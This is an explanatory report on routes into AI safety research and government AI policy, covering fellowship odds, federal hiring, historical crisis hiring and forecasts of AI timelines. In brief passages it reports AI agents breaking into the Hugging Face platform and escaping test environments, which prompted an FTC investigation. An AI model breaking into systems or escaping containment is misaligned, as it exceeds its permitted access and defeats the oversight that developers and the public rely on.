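Applying to several programmes helps less than it would if their decisions were independent. The programmes look for similar people, so a candidate rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by others. Five applications with a 5 per cent chance each therefore give a lower chance of at least one offer than the 23 per cent that independent decisions would give. The applications also take time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), a log of one person's applications, records 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS alone,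 including a coding test and a work sample for a mentor.

MATS and Anthropic both say they consider people with no machine learning experience, and Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate or published papers. Applicants still need strong technical skills. In MATS's experimental track, by far its most popular, research skills counted for half of an applicant's score, technical ability for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent, so mathematics counted for only 7 per cent of the total.

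MATS also reduced the research score by up to 40 per cent if the applicant's experience was in a distant field. A physicist with an excellent publication record could therefore score lower than someone with a weaker record in a closely related subject.

Foreign applicants face fewer legal barriers than they would in the civil service, but they still need permission to work. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, who must have or obtain on their own the right to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or London, though it allows exceptional candidates to work remotely. An Indian engineer with a British work permit could join either programme but couldn't apply for an ordinary competitive service job in Washington.

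There are also few jobs for newcomers afterwards. Three MATS cohorts a year would produce about 360 alumni, who compete with people from every other programme and with experienced engineers leaving industry. Some people do a second fellowship before they find a permanent job, which adds several months of temporary pay. The stipend for the winter MATS programme totals about $17,000.

### Two people with the same degree

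The table compares two hypothetical 24-year-old Americans who finish the same master's degree in computer science, and shows months from each person's application. One gets into MATS on the first attempt and looks for research work afterwards. The other gets a GS-9 policy job that doesn't require a clearance, and gets each promotion up to GS-13 as early as the rules allow. "Independent work" means running a project without close supervision, which usually comes at GS-13 in an agency. "Directing others" means leading a small team, which is common at GS-14.

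| Milestone | Research | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| First paid work | About 4 months (data) | About 3 months (data) |
| Independent work | 12 to 24 months (estimate) | 39 months or more (estimate) |
| Directing others | 36 to 60 months (estimate) | 51 to 75 months (estimate) |

The figures in the first row come from published dates and averages. MATS closed applications for its winter programme on 6 September 2026, and fellows start four and a half months later, on 19 January 2027. For its autumn cohort, the gap was a little under four months. The federal figure is the average hiring time for all federal jobs, 101 days, counted from slightly before an applicant could apply. A Top Secret clearance would often add several months, in which case the researcher would start first.

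For independent work, the lower research estimate consists of four months of waiting, three in the programme and five finding the next position. This seems possible for a good candidate, since a third of the 2024 MATS scholars were doing independent research within five months. The upper figure is a guess. The federal estimate is the time it takes to get hired plus the three years between GS-9 and GS-13.

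The last row is the least certain. Paul Christiano founded his own research centre four years after his doctorate, but he was already well known in the field. Some MATS alumni start an organisation almost immediately and manage people within a year or two, while many good researchers never want to manage anyone. The lower federal figure assumes promotion to GS-14 after one year at GS-13, and the higher one assumes three.

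The gap also depends on the government job. If the second graduate had several years of software experience, she could apply to CAISI for a post at roughly GS-13 level and work independently from the start. The research route saves the most time for people who would otherwise enter government near the bottom of the GS scale.

### Rejected applicants and slow influence

The research column describes someone who succeeds at the first attempt, which few applicants do. In summer 2026, 2,077 MATS applicants received no offer. The programmes publish figures on their alumni but almost nothing about what happens to everyone else. New cohorts start every four months, so someone who gets in on the third attempt starts about eight months later than the table suggests, and many people give up before then.

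Federal averages also leave out applicants whom no agency hired. Only a study that follows applicants to both fields could show which route has the better odds. A fair test would record everyone who applied in the same season and check three years later who was doing paid work in each field.

Working independently also doesn't guarantee influence. A researcher can choose a question and publish the answer, but an AI company has to adopt the result before it changes how anyone builds or tests a model. This sometimes happens quickly. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the work became a key component of the stricter protections it uses for more capable models.

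Anthropic chose that example to attract applicants, and no one has counted the fellowship papers that were never used. A researcher whose method a company adopts still normally has no say in whether the company releases its next model. An analyst has to wait longer for the chance to write a chip threshold, but that threshold can bind every exporter in the country. The research route is faster for someone who mainly wants to produce good technical work. For someone who wants authority over what companies may do, it saves time only if it later leads to a government job or a senior post at a company.

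### AI and the work of junior staff

AI is taking over many of the tasks that junior researchers used to learn from. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

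The agents' success varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, a typical job for a new team member, and 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The figures also cover one company's research in general, and alignment work may differ.

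Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now did much of that work. People still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to scale up a system. Newcomers have usually learned to make these decisions by running many small experiments under someone more experienced. If agents run most of those experiments, a newcomer can test more ideas in a month, but teams have less reason to hire someone who can only carry out instructions.

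OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence about future hiring. The amount of work OpenAI classified as safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September. The company linked the increase to new hires, staff moving from other teams and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Automation and hiring for safety work have grown together, though it isn't clear how many of the new hires were beginners.

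Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for government policy work, so any answer has to start from the tasks involved. Much of a junior policy employee's work is reading and writing, such as answering constituents' letters or summarising public comments on a draft rule. Current models can do a good part of this, and these tasks are probably at least as exposed to automation as a junior researcher's experiments.

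AI will probably take over tasks in policy work more readily than it eliminates the jobs, at least for the next few years. An official has to answer for a directive, and a member of Congress wants someone she trusts in a meeting with lobbyists. Agencies also adopt new software slowly, and staff can't put classified documents into an ordinary commercial chatbot. Checking a policy memo is harder than rerunning an experiment, so a supervisor who drafts a memo with AI still needs somebody to verify it and ask other offices what they will accept.

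Still, people may learn less from a government job even if it survives automation. A House office that no longer needs someone to answer letters full-time could hire another legislative assistant instead. That would help people with policy experience but remove a common first job for those without it. An agency might fill fewer GS-9 posts for the same reason. Applicants would then have to get their early experience elsewhere, such as in a research programme or a think tank.

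### Moving from research into government

A person can move between the two routes. CAISI has offered outside experts several ways to get involved, including federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and joint projects with nonprofits. It has looked for software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in cybersecurity and biology. It has offices in San Francisco and Washington, so a researcher in Berkeley might be able to join the government without leaving the area.

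Fellowship work can count towards a technical post at CAISI, but a fellowship is too short to qualify someone by itself. The lower of the two pay bands in CAISI's recent notice requires 52 weeks of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12. Twelve weeks at MATS followed by four months as an Anthropic fellow come to about 29 weeks, even if CAISI accepts all of it as advanced enough. Another six months in a research job would bring the total past 52 weeks. Someone who started applying for fellowships straight after a master's could reach the minimum in about two years and enter well above GS-9.

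The post is less secure than an ordinary civil service job. Under the notice, the appointment may be extended for up to four years without another competition, and a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial. The job ends with the trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. New staff must also file a confidential financial report within 30 days. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may have to sell them or stay out of work that affects it, which could be costly for anyone coming from a leading developer.

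Christiano moved from research to a senior post at CAISI's predecessor, and some Pivotal alumni have gone to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fellowships also offer a more direct way into policy. MATS has tracks for policy and strategy and for technical governance, and encourages applications from people who know how government works. Policy applicants are no more likely to get an offer than technical applicants. In summer 2026, 3.8 per cent of the people who selected the policy and strategy track got an offer (17 of 445), compared with 6.4 per cent for the experimental track. Applicants could select several tracks, so some of those 17 may have been chosen mainly for technical work.

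## Do crises let newcomers skip the career ladder?

Crises have put some young people into important government work within weeks. But most of the outsiders who gained authority over policy were already eminent in another field or knew someone in charge.

In each of the five emergencies below, the government needed people faster than ordinary hiring could supply them.

| Emergency | How the government brought people in | How fast |
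|---|---|---|
| Wartime research, from 1940 | A new committee paid universities to hire scientists | Committee set up 15 days after Franklin Roosevelt approved it |
| Manhattan Project | The Army paid the University of California to run the Los Alamos laboratory | Scientists began arriving about five months after the choice of director |
| War production | Dollar-a-year posts for executives, temporary "war service" jobs for most others | Weeks for the first executives |
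| After September 2001 | A new law for airport screeners, rules on temporary organisations for staff in Iraq | More than 55,000 screeners in about a year |
| COVID-19 | Temporary excepted posts, contracts and unpaid volunteers | Permission for temporary posts about a week after the national emergency began |

### Scientists in the Second World War

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who was 50, asked Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Bush ran the Carnegie Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and chaired the government's aviation research committee. Harry Hopkins, one of the president's closest advisers, arranged the meeting, and Roosevelt agreed within about 15 minutes. The order creating the National Defense Research Committee relied on a council that Congress had established in 1916 and never abolished. The new committee's members included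 the presidents of Harvard and MIT and the head of Bell Labs. A year later, Roosevelt placed the committee under a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Bush led.

Most of the scientists never joined the federal payroll. The committee signed contracts with universities, which could hire whomever they liked. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, grew from a few dozen people to nearly 4,000. Norman Ramsey finished his doctorate in 1940 and was soon leading the laboratory's group on short-wavelength radar while still in his mid-twenties. He then went to Washington as a radar consultant to the Secretary of War. Ramsey had studied under I. I. Rabi, one of the laboratory's leaders, so he was already known there.

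Robert Oppenheimer was 38 when he became director of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. He had little management experience, but he was a leading theoretical physicist and was already working on the bomb. Richard Feynman arrived at 24, less than a year after his doctorate, and soon led a group of theorists. He too had already worked on the bomb, in a uranium project at Princeton.

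Technical responsibility seldom gave young scientists a say in policy. In 1945 a committee under Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised on using the bomb. It included Bush and the Harvard president, James Conant, and took scientific advice from Oppenheimer and three other eminent physicists. That July about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen the surrender terms and refused them, but the petition apparently never reached him.

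### Executives and economists in war production

The "dollar-a-year men" were business executives who worked for the government for a token salary, usually while their companies kept paying them. William Knudsen, the 61-year-old president of General Motors, was among the first to arrive, in 1940. These men skipped the civil service ladder after they had already reached senior positions in business.

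Some economists rose much younger. John Kenneth Galbraith was 32 when he took charge of price controls in April 1941. He had taught at Harvard and Princeton and had already advised on defence. Robert Nathan was 33 when he became chair of the War Production Board's planning committee in early 1942. He and his former professor Simon Kuznets used national income statistics to show that the armed forces wanted more equipment than the economy could produce, and the military eventually cut its targets. Nathan could make the case because he had spent years compiling those statistics at the Commerce Department.

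Galbraith and Nathan are the best wartime examples of people in their early thirties changing national policy, but they are very unusual. The federal civilian workforce grew from about 1 million in 1940 to 3.8 million in 1945. Even if a thousand young recruits had gained comparable authority, that would have been only one for every 2,800 jobs added. Most newcomers held appointments limited to the war and up to six months afterwards, and by 1947 the workforce had fallen to about 2.1 million.

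Ann Caracristi, one of the newcomers who stayed on, joined the Army's codebreakers in 1942, aged 21 and just out of college. The war gave her a way in, but it took her another 38 years to become deputy director of the NSA, in 1980.

### Hiring after September 2001

In November 2001 Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) a year to put federal screeners in the country's airports. The law let the agency ignore most hiring rules for the screeners, who checked bags and passengers and had no part in policy. The agency's first head, John Magaw, was 66 and had once run the Secret Service.

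The attacks also changed ordinary hiring. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gave agencies across the government access to direct-hire authority, which they now use for AI specialists.

Young people gained much more responsibility in Iraq. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed the country for about a year after the 2003 invasion, hired many of its staff under rules for temporary organisations. The Washington Post reported that Jay Hallen, a 24-year-old with no background in finance who had earlier applied to work at the White House, got the job of reopening Baghdad's stock exchange. Other recruits in their twenties, who had sent their résumés to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, helped manage a $13 billion budget.

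This is the strongest case of a crisis promoting people with few qualifications. Political connections and a willingness to live in a war zone seem to have mattered more than experience. The jobs ended when the authority dissolved in June 2004.

### The COVID-19 response

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 under two very senior people. Moncef Slaoui, its 60-year-old chief adviser, had run the drug company GSK's vaccines business. General Gustave Perna, who handled logistics, already led the Army's supply command.

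Kizzmekia Corbett, a 34-year-old scientist who had worked at the National Institutes of Health since 2014, led her laboratory's research on a coronavirus vaccine. Her team's earlier studies of coronavirus proteins helped it and Moderna start designing a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence. The pandemic made Corbett famous, but Warp Speed's leaders decided which vaccines to buy. Her preparation would have been much less useful in an influenza pandemic.

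In March 2020 the White House adviser Jared Kushner brought in volunteers, many of them in their twenties and from investment and consulting firms, to look for masks and other supplies. One of them, 26-year-old Max Kennedy Jr., later complained to Congress that they lacked relevant experience, used personal email accounts and had orders to prioritize tips from political allies. The volunteers joined a national emergency effort after almost no selection process, but they had no official rank and left within weeks.

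### Legal tools available now

The government can still bring in outsiders quickly, and most of the tools don't require an emergency.

| Tool | What it allows | Main limit | Known use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Part-time or short-term work under looser ethics rules | Expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365 | David Sacks, White House AI and crypto adviser from January 2025 |
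| Expert or consultant appointment | Temporary or occasional work without a competition | No final decisions on policy | No public count |
| Personnel exchange | Work in government while an outside employer pays | The person needs a suitable employer | Industry managers recruited for the Tech Force |
| Emergency excepted appointment | Immediate hiring for a critical need | 30 days, renewable once | None known |
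| Executive reserve | Training outsiders in advance for an emergency | Officials must declare that an emergency exists | None known |

"Special government employee" is an ethics category, so an agency needs a separate power to appoint the person, often as an expert or consultant. Under OPM's rules, these appointees can lead the project they were hired for, but can't manage regular staff, fill in during a staff shortage or do the work of permanent employees. They are supposed to have unusual expertise, which few new graduates could show.

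The intelligence agencies run their own exchange with companies. *IC Public Private Talent Exchange* (2025), a policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires private-sector participants to be US citizens and excludes foreign-owned companies. A company also can't charge a participant's pay directly to a federal contract, and a large AI developer can afford that more easily than a small nonprofit.

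The executive reserve comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It lets the president recruit and train people from outside government for executive jobs in a future emergency. No president appears to have activated the reserve, and Congress has to renew this part of the act periodically. The same section allows unpaid appointments for "persons of outstanding experience and ability", which is similar to the old dollar-a-year arrangement.

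The armed forces can also bring in newcomers at a senior rank. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Officers usually need more than 15 years to reach that rank.

An administration can also hire very young people without a war or a pandemic. On his first day back in office, Trump set up part of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, under the law on temporary organisations that was also used for many of the Iraq appointments. Edward Coristine joined DOGE at 19. In September 2026, Kupor, the OPM director, was still hoping for more recruits like him, according to *More ‘Big Balls’-type young feds are what the OPM chief wants* (Newhouse, 2026), whose title uses Coristine's online nickname. Coristine's rise depended on powerful sponsors,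 and other teenagers with similar skills would probably not have been hired through the government's job site.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump chose four officials already serving in government to lead the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Kupor.

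Clayton, who is 60, had run the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Michael had been a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. After long business careers, both skipped the civil service ladder in 2025 through ordinary political appointments. Ferguson, the youngest of the four at about 40, had already been Senator Mitch McConnell's chief counsel and Virginia's solicitor general.

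The headline *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave Clayton a title that suggests more power than his task force has. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had no budget, no legal authority and no place in the structure of government.

The Force has no money of its own, so it presumably relies on staff paid by other agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) says it is supposed to reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Staff must prepare those meetings and draft the Force's report. There seems to be no public staff list, so it is impossible to say how many of them are young or new to government.

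Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the task force's chairs and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines on 3 December. If junior staff helped to prepare the agreement, a GS-13 already at one of the chairs' agencies would have had a better chance of getting that assignment than an outsider, because the agency could lend her without hiring anyone.

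### The AI talent reserve

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to start work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of people outside government who could help with AI problems "as needed". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Kupor to work with the Secretary of Homeland Security to "initiate efforts to establish" it within 120 days. The deadline was 3 October, the day before Trump announced the Force.

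Kupor could have met that deadline by holding a meeting. The memorandum doesn't set the reserve's opening date, its size or its members' pay, and it makes everything subject to available funding. It also doesn't mention the executive reserve under the Defense Production Act. By early December there seemed to be no public announcement of members or of a way to apply.

The memorandum calls for "non-governmental AI talent", which could include a skilled 25-year-old. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), instead describes "top non-governmental experts". If officials follow the fact sheet, the reserve will mostly suit people with established reputations.

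The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress set up, recommended a civilian technology reserve in 2021, but bills to create it stalled. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* compares the new plan with the rush to find and educate technical talent after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. That effort was slow by the standards of today's AI debates. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act eleven months after the launch, and the students it helped then needed years to finish their degrees.

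The same memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff. The US Tech Force is a more realistic way in for most newcomers because it has hired people. FedScoop reports that the Tech Force recruits on a rolling basis and that NASA launched its own version in March.

### Speed, promotion and preparation

People who say that crises create opportunities may mean that crises speed up hiring, that they help junior people get promoted, or that they reward those who prepared earlier.

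There is strong evidence that crises speed up hiring, at least when leaders also provide money and legal permission. TSA put more than 55,000 screeners in airports in about a year, while the Tech Force took eleven months to get about 500 engineers to work. Screeners need much less training than engineers, but TSA also had a legal deadline and its own budget. The Tech Force had to persuade agencies to pay for its recruits, and calling AI a race or an emergency doesn't remove that obstacle.

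Junior people sometimes get promoted in a crisis, but more often to technical work than to positions with authority over policy. Ramsey and Feynman led research groups, while much older men advised the president. Galbraith and Nathan influenced policy, but both were already trained economists with contacts in Washington. Hallen had neither training nor experience in finance, but his case is hard to generalise from because few people wanted to work in Baghdad.

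Famous cases are a poor guide to a newcomer's odds of advancing, as they are in modern careers. Historians write much more about the 24-year-old who led a group at Los Alamos than about the typist on a war service appointment who lost her job in 1946. The number of temporary jobs suggests that few junior people rose far.

The case for earlier preparation rests on better examples. Bush had run a government research committee, Nathan had his income statistics, and Corbett had worked for six years on the right family of viruses. Their knowledge was immediately useful because nobody else had time to acquire it. But people who prepared for a crisis that never came don't appear in these histories. A fair test would start with a list of specialists drawn up before an emergency and count how many of those specialists the government later called on. No such study seems to exist for any of these cases.

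When prepared people advance in a crisis, their established reputations may also be part of the reason. Officials in a hurry choose people they have heard of, and may overlook a specialist who has the same knowledge but no contacts. Bush had a plan for a research committee, and Hopkins got him in to see the president.

### Conflicts of interest and weak vetting

Executives who worked for the government for a dollar a year made decisions affecting their own industries while still depending on their companies for a living. In 1942 a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman objected that these executives couldn't be impartial. Donald Nelson, who ran war production, replied that he needed their expertise and couldn't get enough of it on government salaries. The committee let the practice continue.

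Slaoui's appointment raised the same problem. He worked on Warp Speed for a dollar as a contractor, so he avoided the disclosure and divestment rules that would have applied to an official. He gave up his seat on Moderna's board and sold his shares in it, but kept about $10 million in GSK shares. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine. The deal doesn't show that Slaoui favoured GSK, but the public had to rely on his word and on whatever checks officials made privately. His experience was also valuable, and the first vaccines were in use seven months after the programme began.

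The people with the most useful knowledge for AI policy often own shares in AI companies or hope to return to one. The White House gave Sacks written waivers that let him work on crypto and AI policy while keeping some investments. Ferguson has a different conflict, between his roles at the FTC and on the Force. Stan reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped from test environments. As a leader of the Force, Ferguson is also supposed to secure the voluntary cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company might tell him less about a safety problem if the information could help the FTC build a case.

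Hiring quickly can also weaken vetting. TSA let some screeners start before it had finished their background checks, and by mid-2003 it had dismissed more than 1,200 of them over problems the checks revealed. The cost of its main recruitment contract rose from $104 million to about $741 million.

The most serious failures happened at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall arrived from Harvard in January 1944, aged 18, and began passing information about the bomb to the Soviet Union later that year. A slower investigation might not have stopped him, because an 18-year-old has little history to check, and he apparently approached the Soviets only after he had the job. Klaus Fuchs, an older physicist who also spied for the Soviets, came with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe.

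## How much time might be left to influence AI policy?

Published forecasts for the arrival of very powerful AI range from 2027 to the 2050s. Much of the range is due to forecasters predicting different events, such as AI taking over the work of AI researchers or outperforming professionals in every office job. Governments would still have important choices to make after either event, so the time left to influence policy is probably longer than the time until such AI arrives.

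### When AI might do its own research

Some career planners watch for full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems could do all the work of improving AI. Each generation of AI might then help build the next, so progress could speed up sharply. In a 2026 post for the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin gave a 25 per cent chance of full automation by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031, based on the views of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

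Greenblatt's April post for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. He had seen AI agents do many months' worth of software work when the results were easy to check, because an agent with a good set of tests can keep correcting its own mistakes. But the agents were poor at judging which ideas to pursue, and he thought that at the current rate they were at least several years from matching the best human researchers at this. He also warned that his probabilities were unstable.

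Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In May he gave a more than 60 per cent chance that AI would be capable of fully autonomous R&D by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Clark can see evidence inside his company that outsiders can't, but Anthropic benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

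The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

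Both predictions assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, although slowing it is one of the main things AI policy might do. The group itself wants companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement.

The forecasters' main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. They concluded that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. They then extended several recent trends, which mostly pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their model, and the simulations that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

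A result that surprising may mean that progress has sped up or that the estimate is wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project also had different evidence about research judgement. The project's August update cited preliminary results in which an Anthropic model matched human experts' judgement on tasks whose answers researchers could verify. If that skill carries over to open-ended questions, automation in 2027 is plausible, but agents might do well on these tests and still waste months on bad ideas.

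### Forecasts for wider abilities

Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The prediction site Metaculus combines nearly 2,000 forecasts of when AI will meet four conditions that define AGI. The median forecast was once 50 years away, but by February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

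Experts surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 expected AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could automate AI research long before it met this standard in law, accountancy and every other office profession.

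The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, said 2047. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't would move the date at which the odds are even to roughly the late 2050s.

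The philosopher Toby Ord uses a definition closer to transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from spring 2026. He forecasts AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with humanity's, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, reported in Multiplier | By June 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
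| Clark, reported by X-Risk Daily | May 2026 | AI capable of fully autonomous R&D | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, reported by 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI with four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
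| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | AGI in every non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Ord, for Forethought | Spring 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 50% by 2038 |

### How accurate forecasts have been

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

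Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, included his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one such problem, on the equations of fluid flow.

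One-year forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent; the actual result was 40.7 per cent. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd thinks many of his forecasts were too low because he expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to partly fade, but it didn't.

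The expert panel that gave 2050 for AGI underestimated how quickly models would improve at software tasks. METR measures how long a software task would take a person, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The experts' median forecast was that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel did, but an error about software tasks doesn't show how much earlier.

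Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most correctly expected little change in employment or economic output. They expected workers to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. A good record of predicting test scores may therefore be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when AI will transform society.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November it thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

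Opinion in the wider field has also moved in both directions. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened just before better coding agents shortened them again. He also warns against reading too much into the agents' success. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds in half of its attempts at a set of tasks never completes about a third of the tasks, so a company couldn't dismiss its staff on the basis of that success rate.

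### Slow institutions and fast technology

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly the effects appear. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to study whether those trials could safely be made faster, which would require changes to regulation as well as better AI.

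Two of the three had already set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay's definition of "normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. If AI spreads in a similar way, officials will still be writing important rules on medicines, employment and legal liability long after the technology can do the work. Someone who takes ten years to build a policy career would then still have plenty to influence.

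The three also doubt that AI is close to automating its own research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended AI research questions. But Kapoor and his co-authors take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

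The modest effects on jobs and output so far fit the view that the economy will adopt AI slowly. That view is less reassuring about AI companies, which can automate their own research without waiting for a hospital or a court to adopt anything. If the resulting system is dangerous, slow adoption elsewhere may provide little protection, and officials may have only months to respond.

### Why a single date misleads

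Ord thinks planners should spread probability over many possible dates. He argues that because informed people disagree so much, settling on a narrow range means assuming that equally capable people are almost certainly wrong. Many forecasters are also less certain than their headline dates suggest.

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within about a year and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 25 years. When Ord divided this distribution by presidential term, 28 per cent fell in Trump's current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent in later terms. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

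Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He says most people would hear "four years" as "between three and five", and might dismiss the forecaster if nothing had happened by then. Uncertainty about the date doesn't justify officials choosing whichever one suits them. A mayor told there is a 20 per cent chance of a volcano erupting next year, for example, can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because by the time the evidence is clear, there may be time only for a crude response.

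The political setting will also depend on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, Trump will probably still be president and the leading companies will be much the same. By 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and China may have a strong chip industry of its own. Much of what an expert knows about today's chip controls could no longer apply by then.

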